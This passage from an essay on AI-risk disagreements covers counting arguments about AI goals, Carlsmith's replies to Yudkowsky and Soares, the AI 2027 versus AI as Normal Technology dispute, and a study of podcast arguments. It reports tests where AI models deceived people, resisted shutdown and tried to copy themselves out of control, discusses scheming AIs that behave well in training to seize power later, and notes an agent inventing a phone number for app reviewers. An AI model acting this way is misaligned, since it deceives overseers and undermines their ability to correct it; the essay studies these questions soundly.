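The defenders mostly agree that goals are not equally likely. In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, one of them argued that a sensible count already favours simple rules, because there are more ways to write a simple rule. Suppose a network has 30 on-off switches. A simple rule that fixes 10 switches leaves 20 free, so about a million settings produce it. A complicated rule that fixes 25 leaves 5 free, so only 32 settings produce it. If training picked settings at random, it would be about 33,000 times as likely to produce the simple rule as the complicated one.

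This explains how a network can learn addition, which is much simpler than a list of arbitrary answers. It is less reassuring about goals, because the defender's example of a very simple goal was "blackness", and an AI that wanted as much blackness as possible would be a disaster.

The same defender thought the comparison with addition fails for scheming. An AI that wants to gain power later will give the right answers in training whatever its goal is, so we can't infer the goal from its answers. But the defender conceded that counting arguments provide "negligible evidence" of doom if scheming is unrealistic for some other reason.

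A critic in the thread asked what counting possible goals adds once people weight them by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, yet anyone can be confident the bias is close to 60%. The critic also mentioned an experiment with the video game CoinRun. In training, the game's coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this. *IABIED Book Review* uses the same experiment as a real example of an AI learning the wrong goal.

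Another defender replied that, on every reasonable weighting he could think of, the bad outcomes still vastly outweighed the good ones. The critic asked why that wouldn't rule out everything deep learning already does well. For example, chatbots can follow instructions in many languages even when their instruction-following examples were all in English. The defender's weighting doesn't answer that question. But an image classifier has nothing to gain by hiding how it will behave later, so its success doesn't show that training would prevent scheming.

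By May 2026, one defender of the counting argument had given the count a much smaller role. In a comment on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, they put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10^9999. Starting from a model trained on human text raised the chance to about 20%, and further training to perhaps 50%. The commenter made these figures up on the spot, but they show how little the final estimate depended on the count. The commenter agreed that "almost all the work" lies in finding out how the details of training change the odds.

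The essay gives counting arguments some weight, more than Belrose and Pope would. It gives them less weight the further the count is from how developers train AI. For example, most possible DNA sequences for an animal as clever as a mouse would probably produce one without legs, but evolution produces plenty of clever animals with legs because it does not pick sequences at random.

### Does an alien mind have to be dangerous?

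Carlsmith thinks premise 1 may well be true. His main objection is that strange motives don't by themselves lead to catastrophe. They make an AI behave oddly in some situations, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires the AI to seek power in disastrous ways in the situations it actually meets.

He compares AI with image classifiers, which can mistake a subtly altered picture for something no person would see in it. Their way of seeing is alien in that sense, but they still recognise most new photographs of cats. Similarly, he imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some odd cases. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is still safe if schmonesty also rules out the lies it would need to take over.

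Carlsmith says people need to be careful about which level of abstraction they mean when they call an AI alien. Its internal circuits could work very differently from a brain's while its overall behaviour stayed close to a person's.

Carlsmith also questions Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI with many drives would want power. They say that at least one preference in a huge mix is likely to be open-ended, so the AI will always want more matter and energy. As an invented example, if an AI had 50 unrelated drives and each had a 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be 92%. Carlsmith replies that alien motives need not be numerous. Even if they are, an AI that would like more power may not try to seize it, because it may also dislike the necessary actions or fear the consequences of failure. These reasons matter little if taking over is effortless, but he doesn't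 think it would be for AIs of intermediate ability, which he wants to use for alignment research.

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer the question *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They write that for a superintelligence "practically every choice becomes extreme", because it has options that no AI or human has had before. They compare this to how almost everything people eat today would have been extreme for their distant ancestors, who could not have invented ice cream.

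They also cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that a system whose goal depends on only some of the things it controls will often push the others to extreme values. For example, if it divides 100 units of land between factories and farms and its goal is only to maximize factories, it will build no farms.

Carlsmith accepts that this could happen but doesn't think it has to. Developers could make an AI more capable only while it has no way to go rogue, and test the finished system before giving it more freedom. The AI would then face new options without having just become much smarter. MIRI's essay *The Problem* gives a reason to doubt that developers would have much time for this, since board-game AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them.

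An AI may also look for ways round its own scruples. If it is pursuing a long-term goal and won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. Carlsmith agrees that this is a real problem, but says it would arise even for an AI with perfectly human ideas about honesty. He has not seen a good argument that small errors in an AI's willingness to accept correction would be as disastrous as Yudkowsky thinks small errors in its values would be. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligence with alien drives, and wants early AIs to help find an alternative.

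### Evidence that both sides claim

In tests up to late 2025, AI models deceived people, resisted being shut down and tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. Yudkowsky and Soares treat odd behaviour in current models as evidence that they are pursuing something other than what people intended. Carlsmith notes that the models mostly did these things for reasons a person can understand, such as finishing a task, being helpful or preventing harm. He had not seen a model reason that humans would hate its ideal world and that it should therefore scheme to take over.

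He was less comfortable with transcripts that OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research published in 2025, which show models reasoning in private during tests for scheming. Some gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind, although he thinks how to interpret them is an open question.

Carlsmith's general complaint is that pessimists learn from AIs' bad behaviour but not from their good behaviour. Suppose the chance of a serious incident this year is 80% under a pessimistic theory and 40% under an optimistic one. An incident would double the odds in favour of the pessimistic theory. A year without one must then cut those odds to a third of their starting value, because the chances of that outcome are 20% under the pessimistic theory and 60% under the optimistic one.

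A commenter answered that Yudkowsky and Soares had hardly changed their minds because of the bad cases either. They were already pessimistic, and their theory predicts good behaviour from an AI that can't yet escape. That is consistent, but it means good behaviour in current models can only be weak evidence against their theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book contains no theory that data could refute.

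*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* defends a similar position by limiting the feared systems to ones that can plot in private and then carry out their plans in the world. It counts only humans and some groups of humans as known examples, which makes studies of today's chatbots nearly irrelevant by definition. The same choice also excludes most of the evidence that could show whether current training methods produce such a system, which is what premise 1 is about.

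### Was there a level mismatch?

The dispute over counting nearly passes the three-part test. Most possible goals could be bad even if training usually produces good ones. When both sides talk about the goals that training produces, the question becomes how training weights them. The second condition is only partly met, because Belrose and Pope never denied that most possible goals are bad. They attacked the step from that claim to a prediction. The original argument lacked a premise linking the two, but once the critics pointed this out, the defenders soon began arguing about the weights too, and the two sides had an ordinary disagreement.

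Carlsmith's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly about different systems, since an AI of intermediate ability could do useful research safely even if a superintelligence with the same drives would kill everyone. But it is mostly an ordinary disagreement about the same systems. Carlsmith thinks current methods might produce an AI that safely follows instructions, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect the attempt to fail. He understands them to agree that such an AI is a better near-term aim than one with perfect values.

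### Two audiences

In June 2023, four researchers debated whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debate in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark said that it does, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell said that it doesn't. The motion is a generic statement, so listeners could take it to mean that AI might cause a catastrophe or that it probably will.

Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, summarises the speakers' positions and admits a heavy bias towards Bengio and Tegmark. By his account, LeCun agreed that superintelligence was possible and that current technology could go wrong, but said that people would keep AI docile and would not build unsafe systems. LeCun could hold these views and still accept that powerful AI tends to be dangerous. But he also denied that intelligence goes with a desire to dominate,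 and Mitchell said that a superintelligence would be smart enough to understand what people really want. Those replies contradict the other side's claims about powerful AI in general, so the debate as a whole fails the first condition.

The summary itself left out a linking premise when it originally gave Bengio's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that this was the probability of superhuman AI, which he had got from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Estimating the probability of catastrophe would also require knowing how likely superhuman AI is to cause one.

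A commenter on the post made a similar point about the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI can be very intelligent and have almost any goal. The commenter thought the thesis was almost certainly true but very weak evidence of danger, because it is about which minds are possible rather than which ones people will build.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were open to changing their minds. Afterwards support was 64%, according to the organisers' updated figures (an earlier figure was 61%). The voting system failed on the night, so people voted later by email, and nobody reported how many did. LeCun and Mitchell won under the debate's rules, which reward the side that gains support, but a three-point change could easily be due to who answered the email.

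An audience at Harvard moved the other way in March 2026, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). Soares spoke about the book for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes discussing it with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. Soares, who is the president of MIRI, thus co-wrote the study of his own talk.

About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged.

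| Familiarity with the topic | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the topic before. Newcomers changed their estimates the most, although every group had started with similar ones. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments. For example, Kestin had asked whether training on human data makes language models easier to align, which bears directly on premise 1. But this explanation is little more than a guess, because only two experts changed their answers.

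The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The survey also didn't ask which premises people accepted. Someone could have raised their estimate because Soares convinced them that training can't produce safe goals, or because they now expected superintelligence sooner. Only the first reason concerns what Carlsmith, Belrose and Pope dispute.

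## Why did the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology talk past each other?

Kestin and Soares asked their audience to assume that AI companies would continue largely unimpeded. In April 2025, two groups had published very different accounts of where that would lead. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. AI takes over the company's programming and then its research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the worst branch of the story, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other, and the two AIs make a deal with each other.

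*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, came out two weeks later. It compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world profoundly, but over decades, because people and institutions take that long to make full use of any powerful general-purpose technology.

Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised Yudkowsky's reactor comparison, also helped write *AI 2027*. He answered Narayanan and Kapoor on the team's behalf in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that his response "mostly talks past us". They decided against a point-by-point answer because they thought they would probably end up talking past him too.

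### What slows AI down?

In a talk based on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divided the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early users work out what to do with the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are limits to how fast each stage can happen.

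AI as Normal Technology uses self-driving cars as one example. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play superhuman chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but this took over two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people, so developers could expand the practice only gradually.

Alexander drew a different lesson from the slow progress of self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so he thought the cars were slow to learn because AI needs far more examples than a person does, and he expects future AI to need fewer. A commenter who had taught people to ride motorcycles doubted that this fully explained the difference. Learners get most of the counterintuitive steering right without being told how, which suggests that they start with useful skills an AI would lack.

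The two accounts disagree mainly about what limits AI. Alexander's team thinks the most important limits are inside AI, where recursive self-improvement can remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor think many are outside it, in clinical trials, regulations and working habits, so an AI can't remove them by redesigning itself. Alexander's team responds that AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so they can improve it quickly, and that a superintelligence could then help overcome the outside limits elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

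In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explained their side with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. Suppose AI makes some of the steps in a ten-year project 100 times faster and leaves the rest alone:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up | Time for the project |
|---|---|---|
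| 50% | 2 times | 5 years |
| 90% | 9 times | 13 months |
| 99% | 50 times | 10 weeks |
| 100% | 100 times | 5 weeks |

This arithmetic doesn't support one side over the other. Someone who expects AI to take over the last 10% of the work should expect an explosion, while someone who thinks half the work will always be waiting for other people should expect the project to take five years.

### The request for a picture of 2045

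Kokotajlo's team often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. They answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. The team then asked about 2035 or 2045, and saw the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this kind of forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They think the future depends heavily on what people and governments choose, which makes their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction".

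Alexander complained that Narayanan and Kapoor would not give a probability of transformative AI by any date. They had compared themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but not for electricity or computers. Alexander took this to mean that they might have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind, though he admitted he was guessing.

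A forecaster often can't use a claim about a class of events to predict when a particular one will happen. A loan officer who knows that most restaurants fail can't say in which month the one on the corner will close. But he can say how many failures he expects within five years, and without such a figure nobody could tell whether he was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor eventually gave a figure in a joint statement with Kokotajlo's team, where they said they expect that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs at which people outperform the best AIs.

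The two sides also disagreed about which question divided them. Alexander called recursive self-improvement the "key point of disagreement" and was surprised to find it "something of a sideshow" in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor said it was not a crux (a question whose answer would change their view), because self-improvement would leave the outside limits in place. However, they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it at least a partial crux.

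### Can AI beat the best human forecasters?

Narayanan and Kapoor made two specific predictions in their original essay. They said that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people with simple automated tools at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Computers win at chess by calculating far more than people can, but they thought that much of the difficulty of forecasting an election comes from chance, and that good teams were already close to the limit of how accurate a forecast can be.

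Alexander agreed that forecasting ability must have a limit but saw no reason to put it at the human level. He wrote that in 1980 the same argument would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and in 2010 at that of individual superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record in forecasting tournaments. He added that humans evolved on the African savanna, where there was no selection pressure to maximize forecasting skill.

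Narayanan and Kapoor read this section several times and still couldn't tell where they and Alexander disagreed. They had argued that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and they asked whether he thought they were claiming that a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections. They agreed with Alexander that better polls and methods would raise the limit on how well people can predict elections, but they had always counted such things as part of human ability.

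Both sides accepted that forecasting would improve. The remaining question was whether AI alone would beat a team of people using the best simple tools of the same period. Answering it requires a rule about which tools count, because an AI is unlikely to do much better than a team that can consult it.

By August 2026 there was some evidence about how well AI could forecast. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander used a scale on which an average person scores about 0 and a perfect forecaster about 100. He put the best AI forecasting systems at 30, professional superforecasters at 35 and the best human team at 40 to 50. He gave about a 70% chance that AI would go far beyond the best humans. To illustrate what that might mean, he took three earlier advances and asked how far a forecasting improvement of the same size as each would shift a prediction market that gives a 50% chance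 to something that does happen.

| Size of AI's lead over the best people | Score | Market moves to |
|---|---|---|
| Same as prediction markets' lead over simple statistics | 56 | 54% |
| Same as the best team's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Same as chess programs' lead over the best players | 85 | 62% |

Alexander acknowledges that these figures are rough, and he calculated some of them with the help of AI. With them, the dispute is still much smaller than it looked in 2025. Even a gain of four percentage points would excite him. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI would not be "meaningfully" better, and they have not said whether four points would qualify.

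### Which users matter?

Alexander first disputed the claim that AI spreads slowly. He cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

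Part of the dispute is verbal, over what it means for a technology to spread. One study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI seems to have spread very fast by the first measure and rather slowly by the second. Narayanan and Kapoor want to count how much people use it and for what, while Alexander pointed out that a government adviser could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in a single session.

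The rest of this dispute passes the three-part test better than most of the earlier disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor made a claim about a whole class of cases, the consequential uses of AI across the economy, such as medicine and criminal justice. Alexander wrote that the pace depends on the most aggressive users, and that most of his team's case rests on three groups: the AI companies, the government and the military. Both claims could be true, since hospitals could take decades to adopt AI while OpenBrain takes a week. Yet Alexander offered the fast adopters as a refutation, and Narayanan and Kapoor said they completely disagreed that adoption was unusually rapid. "AI as Normal Technology" had explicitly left out military AI, so it made no claim about one of Alexander's three groups.

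If both sides talk only about AI companies, the question becomes whether an AI that improves very quickly inside a company could then overcome the limits outside it. Both had already stated their views on this, so clearing up the confusion leaves an ordinary disagreement.

Their main forecasts fail the test's first condition. Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors have median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that people will still do some jobs better than AI for 50 years, which is incompatible with those dates. Their case doesn't rest only on slow adoption. In a podcast that the Carnegie Endowment summarises, Kapoor also makes a claim about the systems' inner workings, saying that current AI is not technically on track to reach general intelligence.

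Readers can also misread the thesis by taking slow economic change as evidence of safety. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan warned in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the arguments about economic change and safety are separate. A company has to reorganise before AI makes it more productive, but a criminal can misuse AI without waiting for that. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders can prepare well enough. They also argue that people can restrain AI that escapes its developers' control, even if alignment remains unsolved. Alexander accepted this for AI of about human ability but doubted that it would work for more capable AI.

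### A search for near-term disagreements

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington. They looked for predictions about the next few years that the two sides strongly disagreed about, and were surprised to find none.

Carlini then drafted a statement based on his conversations with both sides there and at other events. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk magazine in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and their co-author Eli Lifland signed for *AI 2027*.

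First they had to define "strong AGI", because people's different uses of the term had caused substantial confusion. They settled on something like "humans in the cloud", meaning AI systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They could then agree on two conditional claims:

- AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists.
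- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, it will not be a normal technology.

This is roughly the restatement that the third part of the test requires. Once both sides accepted these claims, they could stop arguing about whether AI is "normal" and ask whether strong AGI will arrive soon. The second claim was easy to accept, though, because it nearly follows from the definition of strong AGI. Systems that can switch to any new task as well as the best people can, at lower cost, could hardly affect jobs the way electricity did.

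The two sides also picture strong AGI differently, even though they share a definition of it. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a property of a system together with its surroundings. They don't think anyone can create it in a laboratory by making language models larger, because the system would have to learn from the real world at the real world's pace. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland see current models as early signs of strong AGI, and they expect AI to stop being a normal technology somewhat before it fully meets the definition.

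Most of the other nine points are about policy. The five agreed that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should give current AI control of critical systems, and that AI developers should be open about their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also wanted governments to build expertise and watch for a secret intelligence explosion, which they thought would be dangerous. Alexander had already described Narayanan and Kapoor as perhaps 75% allies and 25% opponents.

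Narayanan and Kapoor had argued shortly before this that the two worldviews are too different to combine, and that trying risks a muddle. The statement doesn't refute that, because it doesn't combine them. The two sides agreed on what would happen before their predictions diverge and on what governments should do in the meantime.

### Were the shared predictions right?

The five thought it possible that a single AI system would match or beat expert humans on the main existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, including ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). That run used a test setup adapted to OpenAI's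 models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. The prediction looks good so far, but the five claimed only that this was possible, so it would have been hard to prove them wrong.

They predicted more boldly that AIs in early 2029 "will not be able to independently discover new science." This prediction has done badly. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard it is to solve a certain kind of logic problem. Lance Fortnow describes the result, which came with a machine-checked proof, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

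The date in the prediction is still more than two years away, but it can only come true in mathematics or theoretical computer science if AI loses an ability it already has. It might still hold for sciences that depend on experiments. Mathematics has few of the external limits that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, because proofs don't need real-world tests such as clinical trials. Their account of what slows AI down could therefore be right even if this forecast fails, although the statement they signed made no exception for mathematics.

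Kokotajlo's team signed it too, which is more surprising because they expected much faster progress. The agreement showed that the two sides were not divided about the next few years, but it was weak evidence about what those years would bring. A prediction that opponents share can look especially trustworthy because their biases ought to cancel out. These five, however, had been looking at much the same evidence and talking to each other for months, and nothing in that process would have exposed a mistake they all made.

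Other parts of the statement are holding up or can't be judged yet. The five expected that people would still do most jobs in early 2029. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's assessment that American unemployment was below 5% and economic growth was average. The five also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. In an experiment that Kapoor and others published in April 2026, an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It lost track of where it had stored the right login details and invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers, and a person had to fix one of these mistakes.

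Strong AGI had not arrived by December 2026. Kokotajlo's team had agreed "only barely" that it probably wouldn't come before 2029, since his own median was 2030. The team has since moved towards earlier dates for a related milestone, the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario was also clearly wrong on some points, such as its prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one by mid-2026.

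### What happened to the promised indicators?

The five ended their joint statement by saying that they were working together on metrics that would show early on which of the two futures was arriving, and they told readers to "Stay tuned." No joint set of metrics appears among the selected essays that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance* up to August 2026, or among the posts that the AI Futures Project published up to early October.

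Each side has developed its own measures. Kokotajlo's team now trusts coding uplift most, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. In the simple version of their model, the excess of uplift above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the excess doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

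The answer depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. If it is 1.2, near the top of the range that the testing organisation METR found in one study, the same calculation gives 33 months. If it is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, the calculation gives 13 months.

More precise figures might not change Narayanan and Kapoor's minds. They wrote in their guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their thesis, because they expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance quickly. This is consistent with their argument, but it means that a measure of what AI can do inside a company can't be strong evidence against their thesis. Revenue, which the AI Futures Project also tracks, is closer to what they care about because it depends on customers finding a use for the product.

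Narayanan and Kapoor's own project, CRUX, comes closest to what the statement promised. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) introduced CRUX, which tests AI agents on long, messy tasks in the real world. The iPhone app was its first experiment. The 17 researchers who launched CRUX have a range of expectations about AI, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*.

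In August 2026, many of the same researchers tested whether AI agents could do AI research, the ability that matters most to Kokotajlo's team. They gave agents the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The papers' authors reviewed both attempts and firmly rejected them. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and in one attempt they left more than half the budget unspent. When an AI reviewer pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

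Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A different kind of test, *TasteVal* (2026), gave a more favourable result in October. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts. The two results are compatible, because an AI could be good at choosing the next experiment and still be bad at running a whole project. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their well-known position could influence how they carry out such tests, and said they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team for future ones.

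## How often is a difference of level the real cause?

In the disputes described so far, differences of level caused some of the confusion, but the two sides mostly disagreed about what AI would do. These disputes can't show how common level mismatches are, because they are few and are known partly for ending without agreement. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared far more arguments, from Lex Fridman's podcast interviews.

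### What did the podcast guests disagree about?

Koçak and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, summarise what guests said about AI's risks and effects in episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. The models then broke the summaries down into conclusions and the premises behind them, and a third model, GPT-4.1, combined their answers. This produced 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 were about existential risk. The models sorted the premises into five types:

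| Type | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | People have always found countermeasures to new technologies (Yann LeCun) |
| Forecast | Something will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | One thing leads to another | Personal AI assistants will block manipulative messages, as spam filters do (LeCun) |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Contact with real people is better than contact with AI (the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman) |
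| Definitional | What a term means or includes | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science (the investor Marc Andreessen) |

About three-quarters of the guests' conclusions relied on at least one unstated premise. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that keeping AI safe permanently would be like keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. The models supplied the missing premise, that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

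The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different guest, which made 9,182 pairs. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could hold both conclusions. If not, they looked for conflicting premises. A conflict counted as a root if it did not depend on any other conflict.

The table shows how the root conflicts divide among the five types. It also gives the results for two other debates, one about jobs and one about human relationships, which the researchers analysed in the same way.

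| Type | Share of premises, existential risk | Share of root conflicts, existential risk | Share of root conflicts, jobs | Share of root conflicts, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 29% | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Forecast | 11% | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 39% | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 17% | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional | 5% | 4% | 0% | 10% |

On existential risk, guests mainly disagreed about what causes what and what will happen. They disagreed about present and past facts only half as often as the number of factual premises would suggest. Differences in values caused few of the conflicts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

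The low figure for values is informative because the method can find disagreements about values where they exist, as in the relationships debate. Eugenia Kuyda, who runs a company that makes AI companions, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with them made users feel better. Huberman, in a separate interview, argued from a preference for human contact, which he could hold without denying Kuyda's claim. However, the relationships debate contained only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions, so its percentages are much less certain than the others.

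An argument that seems to be about values may also turn out to be about a probability. *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* gives an invented example. One person wants to prioritise preventing an AI accident with a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people over reducing the harm AI does to equality and democracy today. The other replies that the chance of such an accident is "1-in-a-gazillion". Until they settle the probability, they can't tell whether their priorities differ.

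Two doctoral students checked the arguments the models had extracted from 30 of the summaries. Both accepted 196 of the 200 without reservation, and neither found anything the models had made up. This is good evidence that the models can break an argument into its parts. But the students worked from the models' own summaries and did not check the later judgements about which conclusions contradicted each other.

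### How many opposing claims were compatible?

The models classified 82% of the pairs on existential risk as contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. That leaves 18% on existential risk, or 1,656 pairs, in which one person could hold both conclusions. This is the closest thing to a count of how often a dispute meets the first condition of the three-part test, that both claims could be true.

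If the models were right, no more than 18% of these pairs could be level mismatches, and the true share is probably much lower. Two conclusions may be compatible simply because they are about different subjects. The second condition requires the parties to treat their claims as contradictory, but most of these guests never spoke to each other, and the models labelled them optimists and pessimists. The third condition requires restating the claims at one level, which no one did.

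The 18% figure is also less precise than it looks. Each optimistic conclusion appears in about 106 pairs, so 16 conclusions vague enough to be compatible with everything on the other side would be enough to produce it. All three models agreed on 86% of the pairs and differed on the other 1,250 or so, which is not far short of the number of compatible pairs.

Some of the errors probably made disagreement look more common than it was, because the researchers designed this step to miss as few disagreements as possible. In the jobs debate, the models initially classified the economist Paul Krugman and the AI researcher Andrew Ng as contradicting each other. Krugman had said that automation today is not a qualitatively different threat from earlier shifts. Ng had said that talk of aligning AGI distracts people from immediate problems such as job losses. The models later found no premises on which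 the two conflicted.

When conclusions do conflict, differences of level can still affect the supporting arguments, as they did when Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo. The study would not show this clearly, because none of its five types records how general a premise is. For example, the models recorded a factual conflict between LeCun's claim that people have always found countermeasures and Yampolskiy's claim that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, but both claims could be true. The two men disagree about the linking premise that a pattern among past technologies carries over to one whose first serious failure could leave no chance to recover.

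Koçak and colleagues also grouped arguments that relied on the same mechanism. The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, which 12 guests made, was that a misaligned superintelligence would displace humanity because most possible goals leave no place for people. The most common optimistic argument, which 10 guests made, was that current AI is narrow and shows no path to superintelligence in the near future.

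The pessimists make a class claim and the optimists make an instance claim, so both could be right. But the optimists also conclude that an AI catastrophe is not credible, which requires a further premise, such as that nobody will find another path later. So differences of level may be common in the reasons people give, even though most of their conclusions do conflict. Pointing out these differences might not bring the two sides much closer, since opponents in a forecasting study of AI risk understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

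### Are they picturing the same AI?

Two people can also talk past each other because they have AIs of different ability in mind. Suppose one researcher wants to teach an AI what counts as murder, using cases that people today can understand. Another objects that the method will fail once AI has changed the world so much that nobody today could judge the new cases. Both may be right, because the first wants an AI about as capable as a person, which could help with the harder problems later, while the second is thinking of a far more capable one.

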